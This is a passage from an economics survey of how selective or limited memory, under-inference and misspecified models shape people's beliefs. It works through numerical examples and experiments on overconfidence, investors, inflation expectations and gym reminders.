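Most people know that their memory is imperfect. To see how much this helps, suppose someone has taken 1,000 tests and passed 500. She recalls 90 percent of her passes and 72 percent of her failures, so 450 passes and 360 failures come to mind and 190 tests are missing. She knows how many tests she has taken. What she infers depends on what she believes about her memory:

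| Her belief about her memory | Pass rate she infers |
|---|---|
| She ignores the missing tests | 56% |
| She forgets passes and failures equally often | 56% |
| She recalls 90% of passes and 81% of failures | 52% |
| She recalls 90% of passes and 72% of failures | 50% |

Suppose a person knows she has forgotten some tests but thinks she is equally likely to forget any result. She assumes the forgotten tests went like the ones she remembers, so knowing about them doesn't change her belief. To correct it, she has to realize that her memory is selective. If she knows exactly how selective it is, the truth is among the explanations that best fit what she remembers, so she can keep choosing an action that really is best.

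A person with selective memory can sometimes reach correct beliefs with only a rough idea of how much she forgets. If she remembers every test she passed, and knows this, she can infer that any test she has forgotten was a failure. She then arrives at the right pass rate even if she badly misjudges how often she forgets failures, as long as she recognizes that she sometimes does.

A gap within a single memory can also be informative. Suppose someone's success rate at two tasks is either 90 percent or 10 percent, and she considers the two rates equally likely. She succeeds at one task and fails at the other, which should leave her undecided, but later she recalls only the success. If she is naive, she becomes 90 percent sure she has the higher rate. If she is sophisticated and knows she would have remembered a second success, she infers that she failed the other task and stays undecided.

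People can make these corrections only if they know how much there was to remember. *Memory Manipulation* (Leung, 2026) studies people who know exactly how selective their memory is but not how many signals they have received. Suppose one of two equally likely hypotheses, A and B, is true, and each signal points to the true one 60 percent of the time. A person recalls 90 percent of the signals for A and 30 percent of those for B. If B is true and she has received 100 signals, she recalls about 36 for A and 18 for B.

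If she knew that there had been 100 signals, she would notice that 46 were missing. Because she tends to forget signals for B, the missing signals would be strong evidence for B, and she would give A a probability of about 0.1 percent. If she instead knew only that the number of signals follows a Poisson distribution, a standard description of random counts, with an average of 50, she would allow for only about 20 missing signals and give A a probability of 79 percent. With 200 signals, she would be almost certain of A.

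Leung proves that this can happen to a perfectly rational person, but only if that person has received far more signals than they had reason to expect. Even 100 would be extremely unusual under the assumed distribution. On average, beliefs do not move in either direction, because people who have received few signals tend to err the other way. They recall little evidence for A and read too much into its absence.

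### Where the memory function comes from

Fudenberg and colleagues take the memory function as given. They can say what someone will believe if she forgets a fifth of her failures, but not why she forgets failures or why she forgets a fifth of them.

A theory of why people forget might also predict when the memory function will change. In a 2002 model by Bénabou and Tirole, a person whose priorities will shift over time can make an effort to reduce the chance that she later recalls bad news. If people forget for reasons like this, they should remember their failures better when forgetting takes more effort. A fixed memory function does not allow for such a change. Other people may also influence what someone recalls. In Leung's theory, sellers and politicians deliberately make some memories easier to recall than others.

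The long-run results also don't show whether information is lost at storage or at recall. Fudenberg and colleagues consider a version in which chance decides once, right after each experience, whether the learner will remember it forever or never. If her behaviour settles, it still settles at a selective-memory equilibrium. Someone who never stored a fifth of her failures can therefore end up with the same belief, 5/9, as someone who stored them all but can't always recall them. A reminder might help the second person, but the first would need a written record of her results.

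## Telling selective recall from a wrong model

Someone who passes half her tests and forgets a fifth of her failures comes to believe that her pass rate is 5/9. Someone else may remember every test but have been certain from the start that her rate is 5/9. The two hold the same belief and make the same decisions. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that, in a fixed environment and under certain conditions, the lasting behaviour that comes from a wrong model can also come from some form of selective memory, and vice versa.

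### Building a memory to match a model

The coin observer who considers only four possible chances of heads settles on 0.6, although the coin is fair and she remembers every flip. To lead someone with a correct model to the same belief, a memory function has to make heads 60 percent of the flips she recalls. If p(y) is the probability of an outcome in the belief to be matched and p*(y) is its true probability, she has to recall outcomes in proportion to p(y)/p*(y):

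m(y) = p(y) / (K p*(y))

K is the largest value of that ratio, so no recall probability exceeds 1. The ratio is 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, for heads and 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, for tails. Dividing both by 1.2 gives a person who recalls every head and two-thirds of the tails. Out of 100 flips, she recalls about 50 heads and 33 tails, which is 60 percent heads. If a ticket that pays $1 on heads costs 55 cents, both people expect to gain 5 cents per ticket, so they keep buying even though they lose 5 cents per ticket on average.

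The same construction works for the buyer of used goods who thinks price and quality are unrelated. Suppose she learns the price and quality of every item. Forty percent are cheap and poor, and 40 percent are expensive and good; these are the ordinary items. Another 10 percent are cheap and good (bargains), and 10 percent are expensive and poor (bad deals). If price and quality were unrelated, each combination would account for 25 percent. The ratio of this share to the actual share is 0.625 for each ordinary combination and 2.5 for bargains and for bad deals. A buyer with a correct model who recalls every bargain and bad deal, but only a quarter of the ordinary items, recalls all four combinations equally often and concludes that price and quality are unrelated.

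The theorem applies only to uniformly strict equilibria, in which the learner's action is the only best one under every belief confined to her best fits. This excludes the seller who switches between prices of 2 and 10, because she is indifferent between them. Fudenberg and colleagues show that without this condition, some equilibria of each type have no counterpart of the other type.

A memory function can reproduce the beliefs of someone with a wrong model only if the model's best fit also gives no probability to outcomes that never happen. Suppose a coin has two heads, and someone considers only 0.5 and 0.9 as possible chances of heads. She settles on 0.9. A person with a correct model could not reach 0.9 by forgetting some of the flips, because she has no tails to remember. Fudenberg and colleagues know of no example in the literature on misspecified learning that breaks this condition.

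### How little the match proves

An economist can always describe selective memory as a wrong model, simply by writing down a model that contains only the belief a person's memory leads her to. For the test-taker, that model would be "my pass rate is 5/9".

The construction in the other direction is more informative, but it starts from the belief and works back to a memory that would produce it. It doesn't show that anyone has such a memory, or that someone who did would end up at the matching equilibrium, since an equilibrium is only a place where behaviour could settle. The new learner starts by considering every possible distribution, so she may hold many beliefs about actions she never takes. Some of these might lead her to act differently, even if one of them supports what she does now.

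The match also holds only for one true distribution. Suppose the buyer's memory stays the same, so that she still recalls every bargain and bad deal and a quarter of the ordinary items, but the market changes. Half of the items are still expensive. The table shows the chance she gives an expensive item of being good:

| Share of items whose price matches their quality | True chance | Buyer with selective memory | Buyer with the wrong model |
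|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| 98% | 98% | 92% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 20% | 50% |

The two buyers agree only in the first market. If price becomes a nearly perfect guide to quality, the forgetful buyer notices, because there are few exceptions for her to remember. If price becomes uninformative, the buyer with the wrong model is right, while the forgetful buyer thinks expensive items are usually poor. An economist who had watched both buyers in the first market could therefore tell them apart after the market changed, provided that the memory function stayed the same.

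### Praise along with criticism

Fudenberg and colleagues propose a test that changes what people remember without changing their ability. Managers sometimes deliver criticism together with praise for something unrelated. If people forget failures because failures are unpleasant, the praise should make the failure easier to recall by making the whole experience less unpleasant.

Suppose that praise raises the share of failures the test-taker recalls from 80 to 95 percent. Her estimate of her own pass rate then falls from 56 to 51 percent. If she does half the work on projects with an equally able colleague, her estimate of his ability rises from 44 to 49 percent, because the results now fall less short of what she expects. If she were instead certain that her own rate was 56 percent, the praise would change neither estimate.

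A 2020 experiment by Procházka, Ovcari and Durinik found that people performed better when their negative feedback came with positive feedback about an unrelated domain. This fits the prediction, but they could also have performed better for other reasons, such as a better mood. A direct test would measure what people remember and what they believe about themselves.

Praise given alongside criticism might help people remember the criticism, but it might also make them take it less seriously or distract them so that they never store it. An experimenter could randomly add praise to some people's criticism and ask everyone to assess themselves on the same day and again a month later. If praise protects the memory of failure, the two groups should start out alike and then diverge as the group that received only criticism becomes more confident. A difference on the first day would mean that praise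 had changed how people took the criticism.

### Remembering the evidence but giving it too little weight

People may also remember all the evidence, or have it in front of them, and still react to it too weakly. Phillips and Edwards described this under-inference in 1966. In the version that Fudenberg and colleagues analyse, a person applies Bayes' rule but raises the probability of each observation to a power m between 0 and 1. If m is 0.8, each observation counts as four-fifths of one.

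Giving an observation 80 percent of its full weight has the same long-run effect on beliefs as recalling it 80 percent of the time, because the sum that determines the best fit, Σ m(y) p*(y) log p(y), is the same. A test-taker who remembers all her failures but counts each as four-fifths of a failure also arrives at 5/9. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that any behaviour that lasts when people under-infer is a selective-memory equilibrium with the same m.

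There are now three people who believe they pass 5/9 of their tests, and two changes are enough to separate them:

| | Forgets a fifth of her failures | Certain of 5/9 from the start | Gives failures too little weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief if her true pass rate were 90% | 92% | 56% | 92% |
| Belief after studying a full record, if her true rate is 50% | 50% | 56% | 56% |

A record helps only the forgetful person, because the others already knew what was in it. It helps her only if she trusts it and uses it in place of her memory.

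Day-to-day changes in belief can also help tell the two apart. If a person gives failures too little weight but forgets nothing, passing a test never makes her think worse of herself. A person with selective recall may think worse of herself the day after passing, because an unusual number of old failures happen to come to mind. For the same reason, her choices should regress to the mean, so that a more cautious choice tends to follow an unusually bold one.

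Forgetting can even protect people from a mistake that under-inference makes permanent. The diner who had three bad meals at a better restaurant goes back when she happens to forget all three. A diner who remembers them but counts each as half a bad meal may still decide to stay away, and then she has no new meals there to change her mind.

These tests need data that experiments on belief updating rarely collect. When they wrote their article, Fudenberg and colleagues had found no data on under-inference that recorded which past observations people recalled. People may also have more than one of these faults. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (2025) analyses learners who have a wrong model and also underweight or overweight new evidence.

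### When a biased reaction amounts to a wrong model

Giving evidence too little weight may be equivalent to having a wrong model. Suppose the lender thinks an applicant is as likely to be safe as risky, then receives a credit report that is right 80 percent of the time. Her belief that the applicant is safe should move to 80 percent if the report is favourable and 20 percent if it is not. If she moves only to 65 or 35 percent, we could say either that she under-reacts or that she applies Bayes' rule perfectly but thinks the report is right only 65 percent of the time.

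Bohren and Hauser (2024), in *Behavioral Foundations of Model Misspecification*, work out when such a translation is possible. They describe a person by an updating rule, which gives her belief after each possible signal, and a belief forecast, which gives how likely she thinks she is, before the signal arrives, to end up with each belief. A misspecified model represents her if applying Bayes' rule to that model produces both.

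For an updating rule alone, the main condition is mild. With two possible states, a person's prior must lie strictly between the lowest and highest beliefs she might move to, unless no signal changes her belief. She breaks this condition if she becomes more confident that an applicant is safe whatever the report contains. Bayes' rule cannot produce that pattern, because someone who expects to be more confident tomorrow in every case should already be more confident today.

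The students who neglected base rates break this rule too. They knew that 15 percent of projects were successes, but their answers, 80 and 20 percent, were both higher. No model of the test, however wrong, can produce both answers from that prior. The answers fit a misspecified model only if the students in effect started from a different prior, such as 50 percent.

The forecast has to satisfy a stricter condition, which is that the average of the beliefs she expects to hold must equal her prior. It must also cover the same beliefs as her updating rule, so that she never reaches a belief she had thought impossible or expects one that she could never reach. Bohren and Hauser prove that if both conditions hold, a misspecified model represents her, and that it is unique apart from differences that never affect her beliefs. When each signal leads to a different belief, the probability that her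 model gives a signal in a particular state is

(her belief in the state after the signal × how likely she thinks the signal is) / her prior for the state

If the lender expects half the reports to be favourable, then under the model a safe applicant has a 65 percent chance (0.65 × 0.5 / 0.5) of getting a favourable report.

A lopsided reaction is harder to represent with a wrong model. Suppose her prior is 50 percent, and she moves to 65 after a favourable report but down to 20 after an unfavourable one. Under any model, the beliefs she expects to hold after the report must average to her prior, so she has to expect two-thirds of reports to be favourable. If we ask her and she correctly says half, the average is 42.5, and no misspecified model fits her reactions. An economist who fits a wrong model to her reactions therefore also assumes that she mispredicts how often reports are favourable,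 which she may not do.

Her reactions to reports don't always reveal how often she expects each kind. Suppose a good report would leave her 80 percent confident, a neutral one 50 percent and a bad one 20 percent. She might expect good and bad reports 10 percent of the time each, or 45 percent of the time each. Her confidence after a report would average 50 percent under either forecast, and she would react to any given report in the same way. But she would pay much more for a report under the second forecast, because she would expect it to be informative more often.

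To identify a person's model, an experimenter has to ask her beforehand what she expects to believe, and then ask what she believes after each signal. Most research measures only the beliefs people hold after a signal. Bohren and Hauser mention an exception by Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann (2022), who measured both while people learned from their own past behaviour in a task that required real effort. Participants interpreted what they had seen without bias but underestimated how much they would learn in future.

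This result applies more readily to under-inference than to selective recall. Bohren and Hauser's updating rule must give the same belief whenever the prior and the signal are the same. A person whose memory varies from day to day violates this requirement, unless what she recalls counts as part of the signal. She may also change her mind without receiving a signal, which someone with a fixed model and a perfect memory would never do.

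### Feedback that fades

In *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs* (Zimmermann 2020), participants took an intelligence test and then received three noisy pieces of feedback on how well they had done compared with others. Positive feedback had a lasting effect on what they believed about their performance. Negative feedback lowered their opinion of themselves at first, but the effect faded.

Zimmermann also measured recall directly. As Fudenberg and colleagues describe the results, everyone could recall the feedback immediately afterwards. A month later, people who had received negative feedback were roughly 20 percent more likely to say that they could not recall it, even though there were only three things to remember and saying so could only lose them money. They were also more likely to report the feedback wrongly.

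Because everyone could recall the feedback at first, Fudenberg and colleagues conclude that selective memory explains the later overconfidence better than selective attention does. The fading is also hard to explain by a wrong model or by under-inference, since either should have affected people's beliefs as soon as they received the feedback. But the fading doesn't perfectly fit the simplest version of selective memory, because that version has a fixed memory function and these participants' recall of bad news got worse with time.

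Zimmermann found that paying people for accurate beliefs reduced the bias. Depending on when the reward was announced, this could help to show whether people had lost the memory of the bad news or only found it hard to retrieve. A reward announced a month after the feedback can work only if people can still retrieve some of it, but one announced at the start might make them store the feedback more carefully.

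### Investors who remember their winners

*Investor Memory* (Gödker, Jiao and Smeets, 2025) reports an experiment in which people remembered too many of the good outcomes of assets they had chosen and too few of the bad ones. Because they relied on these memories, participants became too optimistic about their investments, reinvested too much, and overrated their ability relative to others. The experiment measured recall as well as beliefs and decisions, so it tests more of the theory than a study of overconfidence alone would.

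In an earlier version, *Investor Memory* (Gödker, Jiao and Smeets, 2021), people who had chosen their investments remembered losses less well than gains, but people who had not chosen them, or had only watched the outcomes, did not. This suggests that people forget losses that reflect badly on their own judgment. If losses were simply less memorable than gains, everyone should have shown the bias. A mistaken view of how markets work would not explain the difference either, unless choosing an investment changed that view.

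In *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory*, Huffman, Raymond and Shvets (2022) studied experienced managers who repeatedly competed in a tournament with large rewards and learned their rank each time. The managers still predicted that they would do better than they did, and they remembered their past performance as better than it had been. Those with rosier memories tended to make more overconfident predictions.

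The researchers measured the managers' recall but did not manipulate it, so it is less certain that biased recall caused their overconfidence. A manager who can't remember her last result may guess it from her general opinion of herself. If that opinion is too high for some other reason, such as a wrong model, her guess will be too high as well. Her overconfidence would then have caused the error in recall, even though biased memory would appear to have caused her overconfidence.

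An experimenter could test whether biased recall causes managers' overconfidence by giving some of them their full records before asking for predictions. If it does, their predictions should become more modest. Research on investors that Fudenberg and colleagues cite is consistent with this explanation. Investors were 10 percent less likely to recall a losing investment than a profitable one, and those who relied less on memory were less overconfident.

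### Memories that depend on the market

If recall depends on the present situation, people's beliefs should change along with what comes to mind. In *Investor Memory and Biased Beliefs*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked a large representative sample of Chinese retail investors what they remembered about investing in stocks and what returns they expected, then matched the answers to their transaction records. Investors recalled their past experiences more positively when the market was rising. They also found that what investors recalled explained differences in their expectations better than what had actually happened to them.

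The researchers measured recall, but market prices supplied the cue, so anything else that changes when prices rise could also have affected investors' expectations. Experiments can control the cue. *Investor Beliefs and Asset Prices Under Selective Memory* (Voigt, 2024) cites work by Enke, Schwerter and Zimmermann as further evidence that people form beliefs from memories that resemble the present and are at least partly unaware of how this distorts their beliefs.

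Voigt's own theory shows how such recall could make investors overreact. Suppose the economy does well in half of all years, independently from year to year. An investor recalls 80 percent of the years that resemble the present one and 40 percent of the others. She therefore thinks that two-thirds of years are good when the present one is good, and only a third when it is bad. Her estimate should stay at one half, so on average the next year is worse than she expects after a good year and better than she expects after a bad one.

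An investor who remembers every year equally well could have the same expectations as the forgetful investor if she were certain that good years tend to follow good years, so forecasts alone would not distinguish them. But if we asked both in a good year what share of past years had been good, the one with the wrong model would answer correctly and the forgetful one would say two-thirds.

Asking people what they remember can also reveal overconfidence that has nothing to do with forgetting. In *Disposed to Be Overconfident*, Gödker, Odean and Smeets (2026) propose that investors judge their ability by the gains and losses on what they have sold, ignoring the rest of their portfolio. Customers of a Dutch bank and participants in experiments who sold more often at a gain were overconfident about their ability. Suppose an investor buys ten stocks. Five rise and five fall by the same amount,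 and she sells four winners and one loser. Judging by her sales, she would think she was right four times out of five. If we asked about the four losers she still holds, she could tell us how far each had fallen, but she would not count them as mistakes.

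## When only a few or recent experiences come to mind

The test-taker who forgets a fifth of her failures still remembers about 900 results after taking 1,000 tests and passing half of them. Her belief settles because the number of results she remembers keeps growing. By contrast, someone choosing a restaurant is more likely to think of three past dinners there, and of a different three next week.

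Suppose a restaurant serves a good meal 70 percent of the time, and a diner always recalls three of her past meals there, drawn at random. If she started out considering all rates equally likely, her estimates are:

| Good meals among the three | Chance of recalling this | Her estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34% | 80% |
| 2 | 44% | 60% |
| 1 | 19% | 40% |
| 0 | 3% | 20% |

If she knows that another restaurant is good exactly half the time, she picks the better one on 78 percent of evenings, whether she has eaten at the first a hundred times or ten thousand. Her average estimate also stays at 62 percent, because three meals are too few to outweigh the belief she started with.

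### Stochastic memory equilibrium

In their 2026 paper, Fudenberg and colleagues assume that a naive learner with t past experiences recalls each with probability k/t. Her memory is not selective, because all kinds of experience are equally likely to come to mind, but she recalls only k experiences on average, however many she has had. If k is 3, she recalls nothing 5 percent of the time and exactly three experiences 22 percent of the time.

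What she recalls depends on what she has done. If she takes action a in a share α(a) of periods, and it leads to outcome y with probability p*(y), then the number of such experiences she recalls follows a Poisson distribution with mean k × α(a) × p*(y). The experiences she recalls determine her belief, which determines her action. In a stochastic memory equilibrium, the resulting actions occur with the same frequencies α that produced the memories. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that such an equilibrium always exists, and that if the frequencies of her actions settle down, they settle at such an equilibrium. Her beliefs keep changing from period to period in a stochastic memory equilibrium, whereas they settle in a selective-memory equilibrium.

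Someone with limited memory can look as if her tastes change at random. Fudenberg and colleagues show that limited memory can approximate any pattern of choice that randomly changing tastes could produce, so choices alone are not enough to tell the two apart. An experimenter also has to change what people remember.

### Reminders

One of their examples is a person who decides each day whether to go to the gym. She doubts that it does her any good, so she stays at home unless she recalls a visit that made her feel better. One such memory is enough to persuade her. If visits go well with probability p, the share of days on which she goes satisfies

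α = 1 − exp(−kpα)

Now suppose that on a fraction φ of days, something reminds her of one past visit, chosen at random and not necessarily a good one. The share then satisfies

α = 1 − (1 − pφ) exp(−kpα)

With k = 3 and a reminder on one day in five, the results are:

| Visits that go well | Days at the gym without reminders | Days at the gym with reminders |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | 25% |
| 50% | 58% | 67% |
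| 80% | 88% | 90% |

In the first row, good visits are so rare that she seldom recalls one. She recalls only a few days, and each day she spends at home makes a good visit less likely to be among them, until she stops going. In the other rows, never going is also an equilibrium, but it disappears if she occasionally goes for no particular reason.

Reminders to go to the gym can raise attendance even when they contain no new information, especially among people who seldom go. Calzolari and Nardotto (2017) found that reminders raised attendance by 27 percent among people who had gone less than the median and had no measurable effect on the rest. Regular visitors may also have had less reason to go more often, so the result doesn't establish that memory explains the difference.

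### Rare payoffs and extra options

A short memory puts options with rare successes at a disadvantage. Suppose an investor chooses repeatedly between a certain $49 and a scheme that actually pays $100 on average. At first, she thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the scheme is worthless. She chooses it if she recalls a success or recalls nothing about it, but takes the $49 if she recalls only failures. With k = 4, she chooses the scheme 85 percent of the time if it pays $200 on half of all occasions, but only 37 percent of the time if it pays $1,000 on a tenth of them.

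She would do better if she could recall large successes more easily. Selective memory of extreme events may therefore be useful when a person recalls only a few experiences, although it can only do harm when she recalls an unlimited number.

Adding a bad option can also make people choose a good one less often. Suppose k is 1, and a person chooses between two products, one always good and the other always bad. She initially thinks each is equally likely to be good or bad. Recalling her experience with either product is enough to make the right choice, so she has to guess only when she recalls nothing, which happens 37 percent of the time. She therefore chooses the good product 82 percent of the time. If a second bad product is added and she recalls only one of the bad ones, she has to guess between the other two products. She then chooses the good product 69 percent of the time overall. With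 a perfect memory, she would settle on the good product in both cases.

If memory is limited, people should also respond too weakly to large samples, as the diner does. Someone who under-infers still becomes certain after enough observations, but the diner never does. Fudenberg and colleagues therefore predict that under-reaction will be worse when people see observations one at a time and have no written record. The running table helped the students in the base-rate experiment, but this is weak evidence for the prediction because those students already had every past outcome on their screens.

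As k grows, the equilibria approach those of a person with a perfect memory. When k is small, her initial beliefs still matter. An investor who starts out pessimistic about shares never recalls enough good years to change her mind. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest this could help explain why shares have to offer such high returns.

### News that revives similar memories

So far, chance has decided which experiences come to mind. In Mullainathan (2002), *A Memory-Based Model of Bounded Rationality*, today's events influence what a person recalls. According to an earlier draft, *A Memory Based Model of Bounded Rationality* (Mullainathan, 2000), the probability of recalling a past event is

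m + ρR + χa

Here m is a base rate. R is 1 if she recalled the event in the previous period and 0 otherwise, so ρ measures rehearsal, the tendency of recalling an event to make recalling it again more likely. The variable a is the event's similarity to what is happening now, from 0 to 1, and χ measures how much similarity helps recall.

Suppose an employee is forecasting her salary. Her boss has complimented her ten times and criticised her ten times. Each compliment was a sign of a lasting $1,000 rise in her pay, and each criticism was a sign of a lasting $1,000 cut. With m = 0.1, ρ = 0.5 and χ = 0.2, she recalls each occasion 20 percent of the time in a long quiet spell, so the effects of the compliments and criticisms on her forecast cancel out on average.

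Then her boss compliments her again. The new compliment is just like the earlier ones (a = 1) and half like the criticisms (a = 0.5), which also came from her boss. She now recalls 40 percent of the old compliments and 30 percent of the old criticisms, or four and three on average. Her past salaries, which she has on record, already reflect part of what those occasions meant, so suppose each occasion she recalls moves her forecast by only $500. She recalls one more compliment than criticism on average, which adds $500. News that should have raised her forecast by $1,000 therefore raises it by $1,500.

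Because of rehearsal, some of the overestimate remains after the period in which the news arrives. If nothing happens in the next period, she recalls 30 percent of the old compliments and 25 percent of the old criticisms, so at least half of the overestimate disappears. She then keeps lowering her forecast step by step, and would seem slow to accept bad news to someone who saw only these later revisions.

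She can also under-react. If she forgets the compliment itself, she has to learn about her better prospects again from her pay, which takes time. Mullainathan finds that over-reaction dominates when events are easy to remember and under-reaction when they are easy to forget. The size of the bias also depends on how much the past matters for the forecast. If nearly every change in pay is permanent, her latest salary contains almost all the information she needs, and her memories hardly affect the forecast. An economist can estimate how much the past matters from salary records before asking anyone for a forecast.

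The model also predicts how spending should behave if people remember news about their own careers better than news about the national economy. Individuals should spend too much after good personal news and then cut back, while national spending should respond to national income with a delay. Mullainathan reports support for both patterns, but admits that the assumption about which news people remember is based only on intuition.

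Even an irrelevant event can change beliefs if it resembles informative ones. For example, a fictional speech by a laid-off worker can remind someone of real people who struggled to find jobs. Irrelevant detail can also make evidence easier to recall later. In a 1979 experiment by Thompson, Reyes and Bower, mock jurors read testimony about a drunk driver. In one version the defendant knocked a bowl to the floor, and a more vivid version added guacamole landing on a white carpet. The added details didn't affect judgments of guilt that day, so the jurors apparently didn't consider them informative. By the next day, judgments had shifted towards the side with the vivid testimony. This fits a theory in which memory affects beliefs, but it fits Mullainathan's formula less well, because nothing on the second day resembled the added details.

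### Learning from one's own lifetime

Malmendier and Nagel (2016), in *Learning from Inflation Experiences*, study how experience loses influence over decades. They propose that people give extra weight to inflation they have lived through. In a simplified version of their rule, a person revises her estimate of average inflation every quarter:

new estimate = old estimate + (θ / age) × (latest inflation − old estimate)

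The weight of an experience is roughly proportional to her age in quarters at the time, raised to the power θ − 1. If θ is 1, every quarter of her life has equal weight.

To estimate θ, Malmendier and Nagel used answers to a long-running University of Michigan survey of American consumers. An earlier draft, *Learning from Inflation Experiences* (Malmendier and Nagel, 2012), covers 1953 to 2009 and estimates θ at 3.04. The inflation someone experienced at 20 therefore counts about a quarter as much as the inflation she experienced at 40. When two people's forecasts based on experience alone would differ by one percentage point, their survey answers differ by 0.67 percentage points on average.

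The rule predicts who will be most wrong, and when. Suppose inflation has been 8 percent for ten years and was 2 percent before that. The ten high-inflation years make up 71 percent of the weight for a 30-year-old and 43 percent for a 60-year-old, so the 30-year-old puts average inflation at 6.3 percent and the 60-year-old puts it at 4.6 percent. If inflation then returns to 2 percent and stays there for another ten years, the same two people put it at 3.8 and 3.6 percent, so they both still expect too much inflation but almost agree.

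American data show a similar pattern. Around 1980, people under 40 expected inflation to be up to almost three percentage points higher than people over 60 did, and the difference faded slowly over the following years. In the full version of the rule, people also learn how persistent inflation is. Malmendier and Nagel estimate that the young thought inflation was both higher on average and more persistent, which widened the gap.

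They compared people of different ages in the same quarter, so news that affected everyone equally can't explain the result. The result also didn't change when they accounted for the different goods older people buy. But they didn't measure what anyone recalled. People might remember the 1950s well but consider them irrelevant, or they might never have learned about inflation before they were born.

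In a 2011 study, Malmendier and Nagel found that people who had lived through higher stock returns took more financial risk. The weight of a past return rose with the person's age at the time, raised to a power between 1.1 and 1.9, close to the 2.04 for inflation. Good returns might have made people more optimistic or just more comfortable with risk. The inflation survey measured expectations directly, so it gives clearer evidence about beliefs.

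### Making the best use of a limited memory

The learners described so far don't allow for what they forget. Other economists ask what someone with a limited memory would believe if she used it as well as possible.

Wilson (2014), in *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing*, studies a person who can store only a fixed number of impressions. Suppose a manager must decide whether to promote an employee, who is equally likely to be suitable or not. She doesn't know when she will have to decide, but she expects to receive many reports first, each of which is right 60 percent of the time. She can remember only whether she is against, undecided or in favour.

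An earlier draft, *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing* (Wilson, 2003), works out her best rule. If she is undecided, she should move to "in favour" after a good report and "against" after a bad one. Once there, she should ignore nearly every report that contradicts her. If she responded to all of them, she would often be undecided when the time came to choose. But if she never changed her mind, her opinion would reflect only the first report. She does best by changing it very occasionally. With N possible impressions and reports that are right with probability r, her chance of deciding correctly approaches

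1 / (1 + ((1 − r) / r)^(N−1))

as the number of reports she expects grows. For this manager it is 69 percent, compared with 60 percent if she never changed her mind. With unlimited memory, it would approach 100 percent.

Over a short period, her behaviour looks like confirmatory bias. The same evidence can move two such people's opinions further apart. Suppose two managers can each hold one of four impressions, numbered from 1 (firmly against) to 4 (firmly in favour). One starts at 2 and the other at 3, and both receive a bad report followed by two good ones. The first moves to 1 and most likely stays there, while the second moves to 2, back to 3 and then to 4.

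When reports differ in strength, the best rule uses only the strongest kind on each side. Wilson's manager fits her rule to a single question and knows how it works, whereas Compte's nurse uses one threshold for many questions. When the manager is in favour, she thinks there is a 69 percent chance that the employee is suitable, and she is right 69 percent of the time.

*Optimally Imprecise Memory and Biased Forecasts* (Azeredo da Silveira, Sung and Woodford, 2024) assumes that memory is imprecise and that making it more precise carries a penalty. In an earlier version (2020), a person forecasts a quantity whose average she doesn't know. She sees today's value exactly but has only a noisy memory of what she knew yesterday. She chooses what to remember, and how precisely, by weighing this penalty against the accuracy of her forecasts.

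Suppose a shopkeeper's daily sales vary independently around a fixed average. Each morning, her uncertainty about that average, measured as a variance, is a quarter of the variance of daily sales. She should therefore give today's figure a weight of 0.25 / (0.25 + 1), or one-fifth. Seeing the figure reduces her uncertainty from a quarter to a fifth of the daily variance, but her imperfect memory raises it back to a quarter overnight. She can repeat this for years without becoming any more certain of the average. If today's sales are 10 above her estimate, she raises tomorrow's forecast by 2, although someone who knew the average would not change it.

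The error would be smaller if sales were persistent. If 80 percent of any deviation from the average carried over to the next day, and her estimate of the average again rose by 2, her forecast would rise by 8.4 when it should rise by 8. Azeredo da Silveira and colleagues cite an experiment by Afrouzi and others in which people over-reacted most when successive values were independent, as the theory predicts. Mullainathan's model also predicts more over-reaction when history is more useful for forecasting, but there the over-reaction comes from the memories that news revives. An irrelevant reminder could distinguish the two explanations, because it should affect Mullainathan's employee but not the shopkeeper.

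Using memory optimally therefore doesn't eliminate bias. The manager holds on to first impressions, and the shopkeeper gives too much weight to recent sales. Two shopkeepers who see the same figures will make different forecasts because their memories of the past are imprecise in different ways.

Neither woman has a misspecified model. The manager considers both possibilities, one of which is true. The shopkeeper's prior includes the true average, and she knows how imprecise her memory is. An economist with a complete sales record could predict her errors, but the shopkeeper can't detect the pattern because she can't remember enough past sales and forecasts. If she kept the figures in a ledger and consulted it every morning, her estimate would converge to the true average.

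## Which wrong models survive experience

A ledger helps the shopkeeper because she wants to know her average sales and her only problem is remembering them. Someone with a wrong model may have a complete ledger but see no reason to look up the figures that would reveal her mistake. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues call this idea channeled attention and use it to explain why errors last. In their theory, people notice what would be useful for their decisions if their current model were right, and ignore the rest. They give up the model only if what they noticed is far too unlikely under it.

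### Attentional stability

Suppose half of all colds clear up quickly, with or without a certain medicine. A patient is sure only 20 percent clear up quickly without it, but she doesn't know how well it works. A quick recovery is worth $40 to her, and the medicine costs $8. She tracks the colds she treats and finds that half of them clear up quickly. She credits the medicine with the extra 30 percentage points, which are worth $12, and keeps buying it. She could discover her mistake by tracking untreated colds, her own or her friends', but she thinks she already knows how those turn out.

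To define when such an error lasts, let n_t be everything she has noticed by period t, π her model and λ an alternative to it. What she notices must be enough, in her own view, to make the best decisions, and in the main version of the theory she notices nothing more. The error is attentionally unstable if there is a positive probability that the ratio

P(n_t | π) / P(n_t | λ)

keeps returning ever closer to zero as t grows. Otherwise it is attentionally stable. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues usually take λ to be the truth.

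The patient's n_t contains only treated colds, and her model fits these as well as the true model does, so the ratio stays well above zero. If she also noticed 50 untreated colds, half of which ended quickly, those colds alone would lower the ratio to about 1 in 70,000.

In Schwartzstein's earlier theory, people can fail to notice a variable because their minds are busy. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues instead assume that attention takes almost no effort and that people can look up any past event they consider useful. They regard this as a stress test, because an error that lasts under these easy conditions will probably last elsewhere.

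### A stable error and one that comes to light

People can be wrong about themselves in the same way. Suppose a gym visit is worth $10 to a woman, and the effort costs her anywhere from $0 to $20, with every amount equally likely. When she isn't tempted to put things off, she goes if the effort is below $10. When she is tempted, she counts only 30 percent of the later benefit, so she goes only if the effort is below $3. She believes she is tempted on either 10 or 30 percent of days, but she is tempted every day.

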